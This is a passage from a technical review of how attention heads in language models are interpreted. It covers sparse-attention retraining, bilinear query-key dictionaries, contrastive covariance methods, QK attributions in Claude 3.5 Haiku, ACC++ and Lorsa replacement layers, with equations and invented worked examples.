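The sparse models used fewer heads for each task. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many were needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number fell from 61 to 9. On other standard tasks in GPT-2 and OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. The ranking scores one head at a time, so backup heads can distort it, and it may not find the smallest possible set in either the original or the sparse models.

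Sparse attention doesn't give each unit its own head, though. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features of "large" raise the logit of "small". More than forty heads carried 80% of this effect in the original GPT-2, compared with five in the sparse version. All five attended from the last token to "large". Five heads are much easier to study, but they could still be copies, parts of one unit or five different units.

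### Explaining a model or changing it

The sparse model predicts text about as well as the original but does so in a substantially different way, so an explanation of how it works doesn't automatically apply to the original. Draye and colleagues say they don't aim to preserve the original circuits. On two tasks in GPT-2, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. For individual connections between tokens, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

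This matters most when someone wants to know whether an existing model has a particular mechanism. Finding it in the sparse version at best suggests where to look in the original. If developers deployed the sparse model instead, the explanation would describe the system people use. But they would have to retrain every model they wanted to study, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as the main limitation of the approach. On a single GPU, the training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo.

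Causal head gating stays closer to the original model because it doesn't change its weights. But once many gates are closed, the remaining heads receive inputs they would never get in ordinary use. So a small set of heads that can do the task under those conditions may not be the set the full model relies on.

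## Can queries and keys be decomposed together?

Researchers can decompose a head's queries and keys together, because an attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. The decomposition helps explain why a head attends where it does, which a dictionary of the layer's output can't do. Two methods have had some success on language models. One learns the features of a whole layer at once, and the other starts from a known feature and analyses one head at a time.

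### From features to pairs of features

The attention score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, is bilinear, which means that if we hold either $x_i$ or $x_j$ fixed, the score is a linear function of the other. Suppose we write each vector as a sum of feature directions $u_a$ and $v_b$ with strengths $f_a$ and $g_b$:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a u_a, \qquad x_j = \sum_b g_b v_b$$

Substituting these sums into the score gives

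$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, M_{ab}, \qquad M_{ab} = \frac{u_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The table $M$ depends only on the head's weights and the feature directions (and, with rotary position embedding, on the distance between the two positions). The text determines the strengths. In practice, features reconstruct the residual stream only approximately. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) therefore add bias and error terms when they use this expansion to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

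An invented example is a formal letter that mentions "Ms Okafor" and "Smith Street" and ends in "Ms". The table's rows are features of the destination, and its columns are features of the source.

| | Is a surname | Follows a title |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a title** | 2 | 1 |
| **Is in a formal letter** | 0.5 | 0 |

At the final "Ms", let "is a title" have strength 2 and "is in a formal letter" strength 1. "Okafor" has both source features at strength 1, so its score is 4 + 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5. "Smith" is a surname but doesn't follow a title, so its score is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. If these are the only two sources, "Okafor" gets 88% of the attention. This preference comes entirely from the pair "is a title" and "follows a title", which contributes the 2. The largest term, 4, doesn't affect the preference because both names get it.

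One can compute such a table without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) pass each SAE feature's direction through a head's query and key weights to find what it would add to a query and to a key. Each entry of the table is, up to scaling, the dot product of one feature's query vector and another's key vector. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can influence attention without matching any recognisable input or output token, so a search for token meanings would miss its role.

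### What separate dictionaries miss

A simpler approach would be to train one SAE on the queries and another on the keys. In an informal research note, *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) give two reasons why this isn't enough. One is that separate SAEs produce two lists of features without the table that connects them. For the head above, we would learn that titles matter at the destination and surnames at the source, but not which destination features increase attention to which source features.

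The other reason is that much of the variation in queries and keys has no effect on attention. Suppose two sources have scores of 10 and −3. The second gets about 0.0002% of the attention, so lowering its score to −6 changes almost nothing, even if its key has changed a lot. Queries and keys can also carry information that only later layers use. An SAE trained to minimise squared error has to use features to represent all of this.

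In a head without rotary position embedding, the features an SAE learns from the queries also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) points out that replacing $W_Q$ with $R^{-1}W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $R^\top W_K$, for any invertible matrix $R$, leaves the scores unchanged. For example, we could make one entry of every query ten times larger and the matching entry of every key ten times smaller. The head would attend exactly as before, but an SAE trained on the queries would weight errors in that entry a hundred times as heavily.

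### Bilinear sparse dictionary learning

Wynroe and Sharkey instead train two dictionaries together to rebuild the attention pattern. They tried this on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), with one pair of dictionaries for each layer.

Both dictionaries read the residual stream after normalisation. One encoder turns the stream at the destination into 2,400 coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder outputs the queries of all 12 heads. The other does the same for the keys at the source. Together, the rebuilt queries $\hat q$ and keys $\hat k$ give a rebuilt pattern for every head. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

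$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(A, A(\hat q, \hat k)\big) + D\big(A, A(q, \hat k)\big) + D\big(A, A(\hat q, k)\big) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $A$ is the original pattern and $D$ is the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of attention weights are identical and grows as they become more different. The second and third terms each combine a rebuilt part with an original one, which prevents the dictionaries from learning queries and keys in a rotated coordinate system that gives the same scores. One of the researchers later said that training also worked without these two terms, but took longer and ended with slightly larger errors.

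The next step is to build the interaction table, which has one entry for each combination of query feature, key feature and head. Each entry is the dot product of the two features' decoder vectors, using only the parts that belong to that head. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, the table has about 69 million entries.

The largest entries aren't necessarily the most important. They assume that both features have strength 1, but in real text one of them might usually be much weaker. Some pairs may also never occur together in the right order, so the model can give them a large interaction at no cost. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore train a mask $m$ with one number for each entry, and compute the score in head $h$ as

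$$\hat s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\; m^h_{ab} M^h_{ab}\; g_b(x_j)$$

plus some bias terms. Training again compares the rebuilt pattern with the original, and a sparsity penalty pushes the mask towards zero wherever a pair doesn't help.

### How sparse and how accurate?

On average, 14 to 20 features were active at a time in each dictionary. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the table and left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries per layer. The percentage overstates the sparsity, because 80% to 95% of the features had died during training, and the mask can remove a dead feature's entries without affecting the result.

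| Features still alive after training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the query dictionary | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| In the key dictionary | 524 | 256 | 466 |

In layer 6, for example, the live features and 12 heads allow only about 480,000 entries. Counting only live features, Wynroe and Sharkey put the share of removed entries at 80% to 90%, which is still fairly sparse but far below 99.9%.

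The small number of live features could mean that GPT-2's QK circuits use few features. It could also mean that the dictionaries were poorly trained, since the researchers did nothing to revive dead features. They suspect both explanations are partly right. The number of live features barely changed with dictionary size or learning rate, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

To test accuracy, they ran GPT-2 with the rebuilt patterns in place of the originals. The model recovered almost all of the performance it lost when they removed a layer's patterns. But they note that removing the patterns does little damage compared with removing other components, so even a mediocre reconstruction might have done well on this test. In the examples they plotted, the rebuilt patterns looked very close to the originals, with small errors where a head spread its attention widely.

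The researchers also trained dictionaries on squared error. These needed around 16,000 features instead of 2,400 to rebuild the patterns about as well. This supports the argument that ordinary dictionaries waste capacity on irrelevant variation, though the researchers hadn't spent long tuning them.

### Names, dates and the start of the text

Wynroe and Sharkey checked the method on two heads from the indirect-object circuit, the name mover 10.0 and the negative name mover 10.7. The same feature pair was the most active in both heads. The pair's key feature activates on names, and its query feature activates on words such as prepositions and conjunctions, which often come before a name.

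Another query feature, which activated on titles, also interacted strongly with the key feature for names. Head 10.0 didn't respond equally to these query features. The researchers suggest that moving names may be several tasks, divided between heads according to context, which could explain why the model has so many name movers that look redundant. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing individual pairs.

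Other pairs came from a random sample. In one, the query feature activates on months and the key feature on numbers, perhaps because an earlier number is a reasonable guess for the day of the month. Another connects prompts to follow or subscribe with earlier social media prompts that reveal the subject. Many of the remaining features and pairs were hard to interpret. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that it's easy to see a meaning that isn't there when interpreting a feature from its strongest examples, and probably twice as easy for a pair.

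Some query features were active on a surprisingly large share of tokens and could not be interpreted on their own. In the interaction table, one of them was strongly paired with a key feature that activates only on the start-of-text marker, and the pair affected several heads. Heads often attend to this marker when their function doesn't apply to the current token, so the query feature may switch them off, which would explain why it is active so often.

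A commenter worried that the dictionaries would mix position with meaning, since GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream. They proposed measuring the share of each feature's variation that is explained by position alone. In a clean dictionary, that share should be near 0% or 100% for each feature.

### What the table shows about shared heads

All heads in the layer share the same dictionaries, but each head has its own slice of the interaction table. If several heads respond to the same pair of features, that pair has a nonzero entry in each of their slices. With separate dictionaries for each head, a researcher would first have to work out which features correspond across heads. Wynroe and Sharkey call information about these shared pairs useful for studying superposition among heads, but far from sufficient.

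One reason is that the layer never adds scores from different heads, because each head applies its own softmax. Two heads can attend to the same thing in parallel, or to complementary things, but they share a computation only when the layer adds their outputs. For example, name heads 10.0 and 10.7 have the same top pair, but one raises the name's logit and the other lowers it, so the shared pair doesn't make them a single attention unit. The method leaves out the OV circuits.

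The toy model that names two signal tokens by elimination is a harder case. Its destination token is always 0, so a table for the two heads needs only one query feature. With invented scores, it could look like this:

| Key feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Head 2 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The entries show that the heads have opposite priorities, and that head 1 attends to 3 only if there is no 2. This is much more than either attention pattern shows. But no entry represents the pair of 3 and 4, which the model identifies only by adding the heads' outputs.

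Jermyn and colleagues tried a more direct way to find query-key functions that several heads share. Their approach, QK diagonalization, pairs the first query feature only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on, so that each pair is one unit. They began with single heads and then trained on all the heads of a layer together:

$$\hat s^h_{ij} = \sum_k w_{hk}\, f_k(i)\, g_k(j)$$

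The learned weight $w_{hk}$ determines how much pair $k$ adds to the scores of head $h$, so a pair that several heads use would have several large weights.

The team used one query direction and one key direction per pair, and struggled to match the original attention patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of active features. Around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, however many features the dictionary had. When the team trained on all the heads, the other features tended to cancel out, with half adding to the attention scores and half subtracting from them. Some induction features were quite specific, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K.

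The team suspected that one direction per side is too restrictive, and moved on to pairs with several directions per side. In the table for "Ms", for example, "is a title" interacts with two source features, so a method that allows each feature only one partner has to duplicate "is a title" or blend it with another feature. Wynroe and Sharkey's table allows any number of partners, but is harder to read.

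### Starting from a known feature

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a feature in advance and find where a head's queries and keys encode it. Their method doesn't require training a dictionary.

Suppose the head matches items on two hidden properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and we want to find $z_1$. For each query $q$, we take one key whose $z_1$ matches the query's and one whose $z_1$ differs. Both keys have the same $z_2$, drawn at random. The method averages the matrix $qk^\top$ over many examples of each kind and subtracts:

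$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Each entry of $qk^\top$ multiplies one entry of the query by one entry of the key. If both properties average zero and are independent, the products of $z_1$ with $z_2$ average out. The products of $z_2$ with $z_2$ are the same in both conditions, so they cancel in the subtraction. That leaves

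$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \Big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top]\Big) A_1^\top W_K^\top$$

where $z_1'$ is the value that doesn't match, and $B_1$ and $A_1$ are the matrices that write $z_1$ into the residual stream at the destination and the source.

If $z_1$ is a single number, either +1 or −1, the product is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The bracket is then 2, and $\Delta C$ is twice the query direction for $z_1$ times the key direction for $z_1$. For properties with more dimensions, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives a set of query directions and a set of key directions. The number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the sum of their squares is an estimate of how many dimensions the property has.

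Lee and colleagues tested this on single heads they trained themselves. Each head received 16 items, each with two hidden vectors and one of ten labels. A separate selector vector encoded the two hidden vectors of one item in a different way, and the head had to find that item and return its label. The queries and keys had 8 or 16 dimensions. As long as the two hidden vectors' combined dimensions did not exceed this number, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each vector.

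The method also found the right directions. When the researchers swapped only the parts of the correct item's key and another item's key that encode the two properties, all of the attention moved to the other item. Swapping random directions had much less effect, except when the two properties filled nearly the whole space, because a random swap then exchanges almost the entire key.

### When features outnumber dimensions

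The method fails when the hidden vectors have more dimensions than the head. Suppose each hidden vector has twelve dimensions and the head has eight. To match every hidden number only with itself, the interaction table would need twelve nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank would be 12. But the rank can't exceed 8, so some numbers have to interact with others.

The trained heads did have such interactions between parts of $z_1$ and parts of $z_2$, and the method no longer recovered the correct number of dimensions. Even so, the heads with on-off properties reached 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues think the softmax makes this possible, because the right item only needs the highest score. Since the layer has only one head, this is superposition of features inside that head's queries and keys rather than attention head superposition.

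A subtler problem appeared when everything did fit. The heads often matched each number in $z_1$ separately, so the model used several features where the researchers had defined one. The method finds the feature researchers specify, which may not be the unit the model uses.

### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They first looked at filter heads, which attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruit. The positive keys came from items in that category and the negative keys from the other items. For five categories in Llama, each contrast gave a single direction. Swapping the part of the keys that lies along those five directions moved much more attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, than swapping five random dimensions did. It didn't move all of the attention, so the heads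 must use other features too.

The second task was to remember which object was in which box, in prompts like "The jam is in box Z". A model can find the box by the object's position in the list or by its identity. The researchers isolated position by comparing the box in the matching position with the others, and identity by pairing each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object in the same position. They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

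Place usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had a negligible effect. This is good causal evidence that these dimensions steer the heads' attention, but the experiments didn't measure the effect on the model's answers.

The same directions can also be used to split individual attention scores. The score is linear in the query, so one can divide the query into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder, and compute a score from each. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on place, though that may just be because the identity part has more dimensions. A visible part of the scores remained unexplained. If the place and identity parts overlap, the split depends on which is removed first.

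The method analyses each head separately, because each $\Delta C$ uses the queries and keys of one head. Nine heads that attend to the correct box could be copies of one another, or could each rely on different clues, and they can be compared only after each has been analysed. Even then, one would have to translate the directions back to the residual stream before comparing them, because every head has its own query and key coordinates.

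It also requires researchers to know which feature they are looking for. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) avoids this by decomposing $W_{QK}$ itself into pairs of singular vectors. In a toy model, a few pairs accounted for the attention between two tokens only if a feature pair of interest was present. In Pythia, the attention of heads from the indirect-object circuit generally depended on fewer pairs as training progressed. But this method also works on one head at a time, and a head has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ such pairs, so the features can't each have their own pair if there are more than $d_{\text{head}}$ of them.

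## Can known features explain where heads attend?

Features from an ordinary dictionary of the residual stream can explain part of why heads attend where they do on a particular prompt. Kamath and colleagues showed this for Claude 3.5 Haiku by expanding attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They also measured which heads carry a given piece of information, which identifies many of the heads in a shared computation, but they still explained each head separately.

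### What attribution graphs left out

The method extends the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which describe how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. Most of a graph's nodes are features that are active on the prompt. The others are input tokens, possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to a later feature, the edge between them has weight 1. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. By default, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

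Effects add up in this way only if they are linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse layers trained to imitate them, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between two positions but not why a head attended from one to the other.

On some prompts, the main thing one wants to know is why heads attend where they do. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier name to the output, which shows little more than that the name appeared earlier. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to option B without showing why the model chose it over A or C. Ameisen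 and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They also warn that even studying the QK circuits could mislead if done one head at a time, because the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads.

### Which heads carry an edge

Kamath and colleagues use features from SAEs trained on the residual stream to expand one head's attention score for one pair of positions into terms. They call these terms QK attributions and sort them by size. Each one has a readable label for the destination and another for the source.

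To find the heads worth explaining, they split each edge of the graph by head. Suppose an edge runs from a feature $s$ at position $j$ to a feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. With strengths $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$\ell_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

This is the head loading. The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention it pays to the source. Here is an invented edge with $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 3$:

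| Head | OV effect | Attention | Head loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Heads 1 and 2 carry 97% of the attention part of this edge. Head 3 attends to the source more than any other head, but moves different information. Head 4 could move the right information, but hardly attends to the source. Neither the attention pattern nor the OV circuit alone would have been enough to identify heads 1 and 2.

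The formula works only if the two features are one layer apart. In the original graphs, an edge could skip many layers, and at each one the information could pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options for each layer crossed. Five layers allow $13^5$, or about 371,000, paths, before counting the different positions a path could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by putting features at every layer. Several heads can still carry an edge in parallel, but a chain of heads now appears as several edges with features in between.

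They also tried placing features on the output of each attention layer, and using multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer with features that reuse the original heads' attention patterns. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Residual stream features avoid this, but the edges between them pass through the original MLP layers. Because those layers aren't linear, an attribution may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt studied.

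### Aunt Sally

To repeat "Sally" by induction, the model has to mark the first "Sally" as a word that followed "Aunt", then find that mark when "Aunt" appears again.

Kamath and colleagues found many edges from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most turned an "Aunt" feature into a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones went through the same subset of heads. Most of these heads' scores were explained by pairs of features, with first-name features at the destination and features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", at the source. This can't be the full explanation, because the analysis ignored position. If a text contains several titles, "Sally" should receive information from the nearest one.

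A small set of heads then carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK circuits seemed to combine two heuristics, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. This differs from a standard induction head, which finds whatever token followed the earlier "Aunt".

To test this, the team selected heads with high loadings and removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the "Sally" token. They removed them only where these heads compute their attention scores and left the input to the OV circuits unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. After the edit, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good causal evidence that these features steer the heads' attention on this prompt.

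However, the team had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of heads, which is a lot for copying one name. They suspect the hydra effect, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" once the edited ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't editing, they got the same result by editing fewer than half as many. So compensation probably accounts for a good part of the total, though the team left closer study of it for later. We also don't know what each of the remaining heads contributes, since the team edited them as a group.

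A variant of the prompt shows that these scores can have several independent causes. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the destination matched features for "the token after Mary" at the source. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little to the score.

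A QK circuit with only one query direction and one key direction couldn't do this. Each entry of its interaction table would be a query number times a key number, so the two matching entries would have the same product as the two cross entries. If both matching entries were 3, the cross entries would multiply to 9, so neither could be zero. This fits Jermyn and colleagues' suspicion that one direction per side, as in their QK diagonalization, is too restrictive.

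### Opposites in French

Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the team guessed that "opposite heads" reverse the meaning of a word as they move it. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace these edges to a limited set of heads.

They then inhibited the features for "opposite" on the query side. The model became much less likely to predict "grand" and more likely to predict "petit" itself and similar words such as "faible" (weak). Inhibiting features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. So the heads act when the destination contains the information that an opposite is coming, and they attend preferentially to adjectives, neither of which the original graph showed.

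Haiku's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model. The nearest independent check comes from Draye and colleagues, who used an English version of the prompt on GPT-2, both in its original form and after training it to attend to fewer tokens. They report that their results agree with the Haiku case. The two do seem to agree in general, since in both a set of heads turns a word into its opposite, and query and key features determine where those heads attend. But the details seem to differ. In the sparse GPT-2, the keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large", while the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed tokens. In Haiku, editing "opposite" features in the queries had the largest effect.

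Draye and colleagues also measured how many heads carry an edge in ten graphs covering several tasks. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads than the original and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. Computing the loadings for one graph took minutes instead of hours. Their results suggest edges in an ordinary model are spread over many heads, which makes a list of head loadings long and slow to interpret.

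### Choosing answer B

In the question about World War II, the heads that carried "B" to the end of the prompt responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Part of this response came from the query bias, which is the same at every destination, so these heads always have some tendency to attend to correct answers. The tendency is stronger when features at the destination indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

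Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some runs also added them to option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. This partly fills the gap in the original graph. We learn how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but much less about how it came to mark that option. The "correct answer" features seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Beyond that, error nodes hid the inputs.

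Studying a head on one prompt can also suggest too narrow a role for it. Luger and colleagues found this when they examined how an answer-selecting head from this study behaved on ordinary text. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and checked which other features ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features were nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, but the key weights mapped them to similar directions, which supports the team's guess that the head has one broad role.

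The same follow-up applied the idea to the OV circuit, writing a head's output as a sum over pairs of features, one read at the source and one written at the destination. One head attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". Its top QK pair matched the vowel sound at the end of one line with a line break after the same sound. Its top OV pair copied the line break. So the head works like an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens, with the approximate matching done entirely in the QK circuit.

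### Checking whether bananas are yellow

The study's most interesting evidence on groups of heads comes from a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

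They found two sets of heads instead. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Pairing a banana feature with a yellow feature raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. Pairing it with a red feature has the opposite effect. The OV circuits of the concordance heads then write features for a plausible property, which lead to "Yes", while those of the discordance heads write features for a discordant statement, which lead to "No".

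On the yellow prompt, the team weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries only. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by using features for numbers that are 5 apart. The team calls its conclusion preliminary and doesn't know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

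Scaling the output of a single head from either set was enough to flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Flipping "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took stronger steering than flipping "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. The team suggests that each concordance head may check a different aspect of the statement, so that a "Yes" requires all of them, while one discordance head is enough for a "No". This would be a good example of a computation divided between heads. But the team didn't identify any of these aspects, and combining several identical heads would also strengthen the effect.

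### Competition between positions

A QK attribution explains a single attention score, but the attention pattern depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but have no automatic way to find the inhibitory feature pairs that matter.

Sorting pairs by size can also put the wrong one first. In the invented letter that ends in "Ms", the largest pair raises the scores of both names equally, so it doesn't explain why the head attends to one name more than the other.

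*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part, which gives four terms for each attention score. The two terms that contain the average key are the same for every source token, so they cancel in the softmax and can be ignored. Of the other two, one measures how much the head favours a source regardless of the destination, and the other how much it does so because of the destination. In multiple-choice questions, the general tendency to attend to correct answers appears in the first of these two terms.

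Inhibition is harder to explain, because a head can attend to one token because of features at another. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from a country's name to the one city in a list that is not in that country. After subtracting averages, they found that the country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends to the foreign city mainly because the other cities have lower scores, which an attribution for the foreign city alone would miss. In an informal note from November 2025, Anthropic also found that negative feature pairs can keep heads from attending to the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

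*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method, ACC++, which includes the competition from the start. It needs only one run of the model and no trained dictionary. ACC++ splits a head's $W_{QK}$ into pairs of singular vectors and the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. Each candidate signal is what one component wrote along one singular vector, and together the candidates account for the scores exactly.

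The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes them one at a time, starting from the top and recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. On the source side, it also removes each signal from all the competing positions, so a signal that raises every score equally is counted as having no effect.

This makes the explanations much smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, explanations from an earlier version that used scores before the softmax averaged 205 components and 639 connections per prompt, compared with 85 and 154 for ACC++. The two versions also define their candidates differently, so not all of the reduction comes from the softmax.

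The signals don't come with labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, since a vague description can pass it. The lower shares in larger models are discouraging, although three models aren't enough to establish a trend. The method also can't trace what caused the outputs of MLP layers.

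### A list of heads instead of a unit

For studying shared computations, head loadings improve on frozen attention patterns because they show which heads carry an edge and how much each one contributes. QK attributions show whether those heads respond to similar features. When they do, as with the heads that connect "Aunt" to "Sally", it's reasonable to suspect that the heads carry out one attention unit together.

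The method doesn't build that unit, though. Attention scores, unlike head loadings, don't add up across heads, so the researcher gets a separate list of feature pairs for each head. The researcher then has to judge whether the heads are copies, parts of one unit, or different units that moved the same information.

Grouping heads by edge also misses some kinds of sharing. In the toy model that identifies two tokens by elimination, one head attends to 3 and the other to 4. An edge has a single source position, so these heads would appear on different edges even though the model needs both to identify the pair. In the two-head if-statement, the cancelling head writes nothing when the skip-trigram is present, so its loading would be zero on the texts where the model makes the prediction.

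ACC++ has the same difficulty with groups. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 each wrote a signal to "Kelly" that the language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover head 9.9 used this signal to attend to "Kelly". It's useful to know that four heads supply the same information, but the graph has four separate connections and doesn't show whether the model needs all of them. When the correct name came first in the sentence, head 9.9 relied on more general signals about parallel structure. A unit defined by the feature pairs on one prompt could therefore be too narrow to cover other prompts where the head's output has the same purpose.

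One way around this is to apply QK attributions to the units of a replacement layer instead of the original heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for Qwen3-1.7B, in which units of the replacement layer Lorsa appear as nodes. For each unit, users can see the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. A single list of pairs can then describe a computation that the original model spreads over several heads, if the replacement layer has learned to represent that computation as one unit.

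## Can a layer be replaced by thousands of narrow heads?

Thousands of narrow heads can reproduce most of an attention layer's output, and many of them have a clear role. Some also perform a computation that the original model spreads over two or more heads. But they aren't fully separate, because large groups of them share the same query and key weights.

The most developed replacement layer of this kind is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, from the OpenMOSS team. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa layers to imitate every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B.

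### How Lorsa works

A Lorsa layer reads the same residual stream as the original layer and learns to predict its output. Each of its heads can move only a single number. The heads come in groups, and each group $g$ computes one attention pattern $A^g$ from its query and key weights in the usual way. Head $h$ in that group then reads one number from each source token and averages these numbers with the group's pattern:

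$$v^h_j = w_v^h \cdot x_j, \qquad z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^g_{ij}\, v^h_j$$

The result $z^h_i$ is the head's activation. At each position, the layer keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations and ignores the rest. Each remaining head writes along a single direction $w_o^h$, so the output is

$$\hat o_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^h_i\, w_o^h$$

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry". One group of heads puts 0.9 of its attention on "Potter" and 0.1 on the start of the text. A head in this group that reads surnames gets 4 from "Potter" and 0 from the start, so its activation is 3.6. Another head in the group reads the word "you", gets 0 from both, and writes nothing. The two heads have the same attention pattern but move different information.

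Training minimises the squared error between the Lorsa output and the original output, on text sampled from 800 million tokens for each model. It uses no sparsity penalty, because the limit of $K$ heads already makes the layer sparse. An SAE trained on the layer's output has an easier task, since it receives the vector it has to rebuild, while Lorsa receives only the layer's input and has to compute where to attend.

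| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Groups with their own query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads per group | 64 | 128 |
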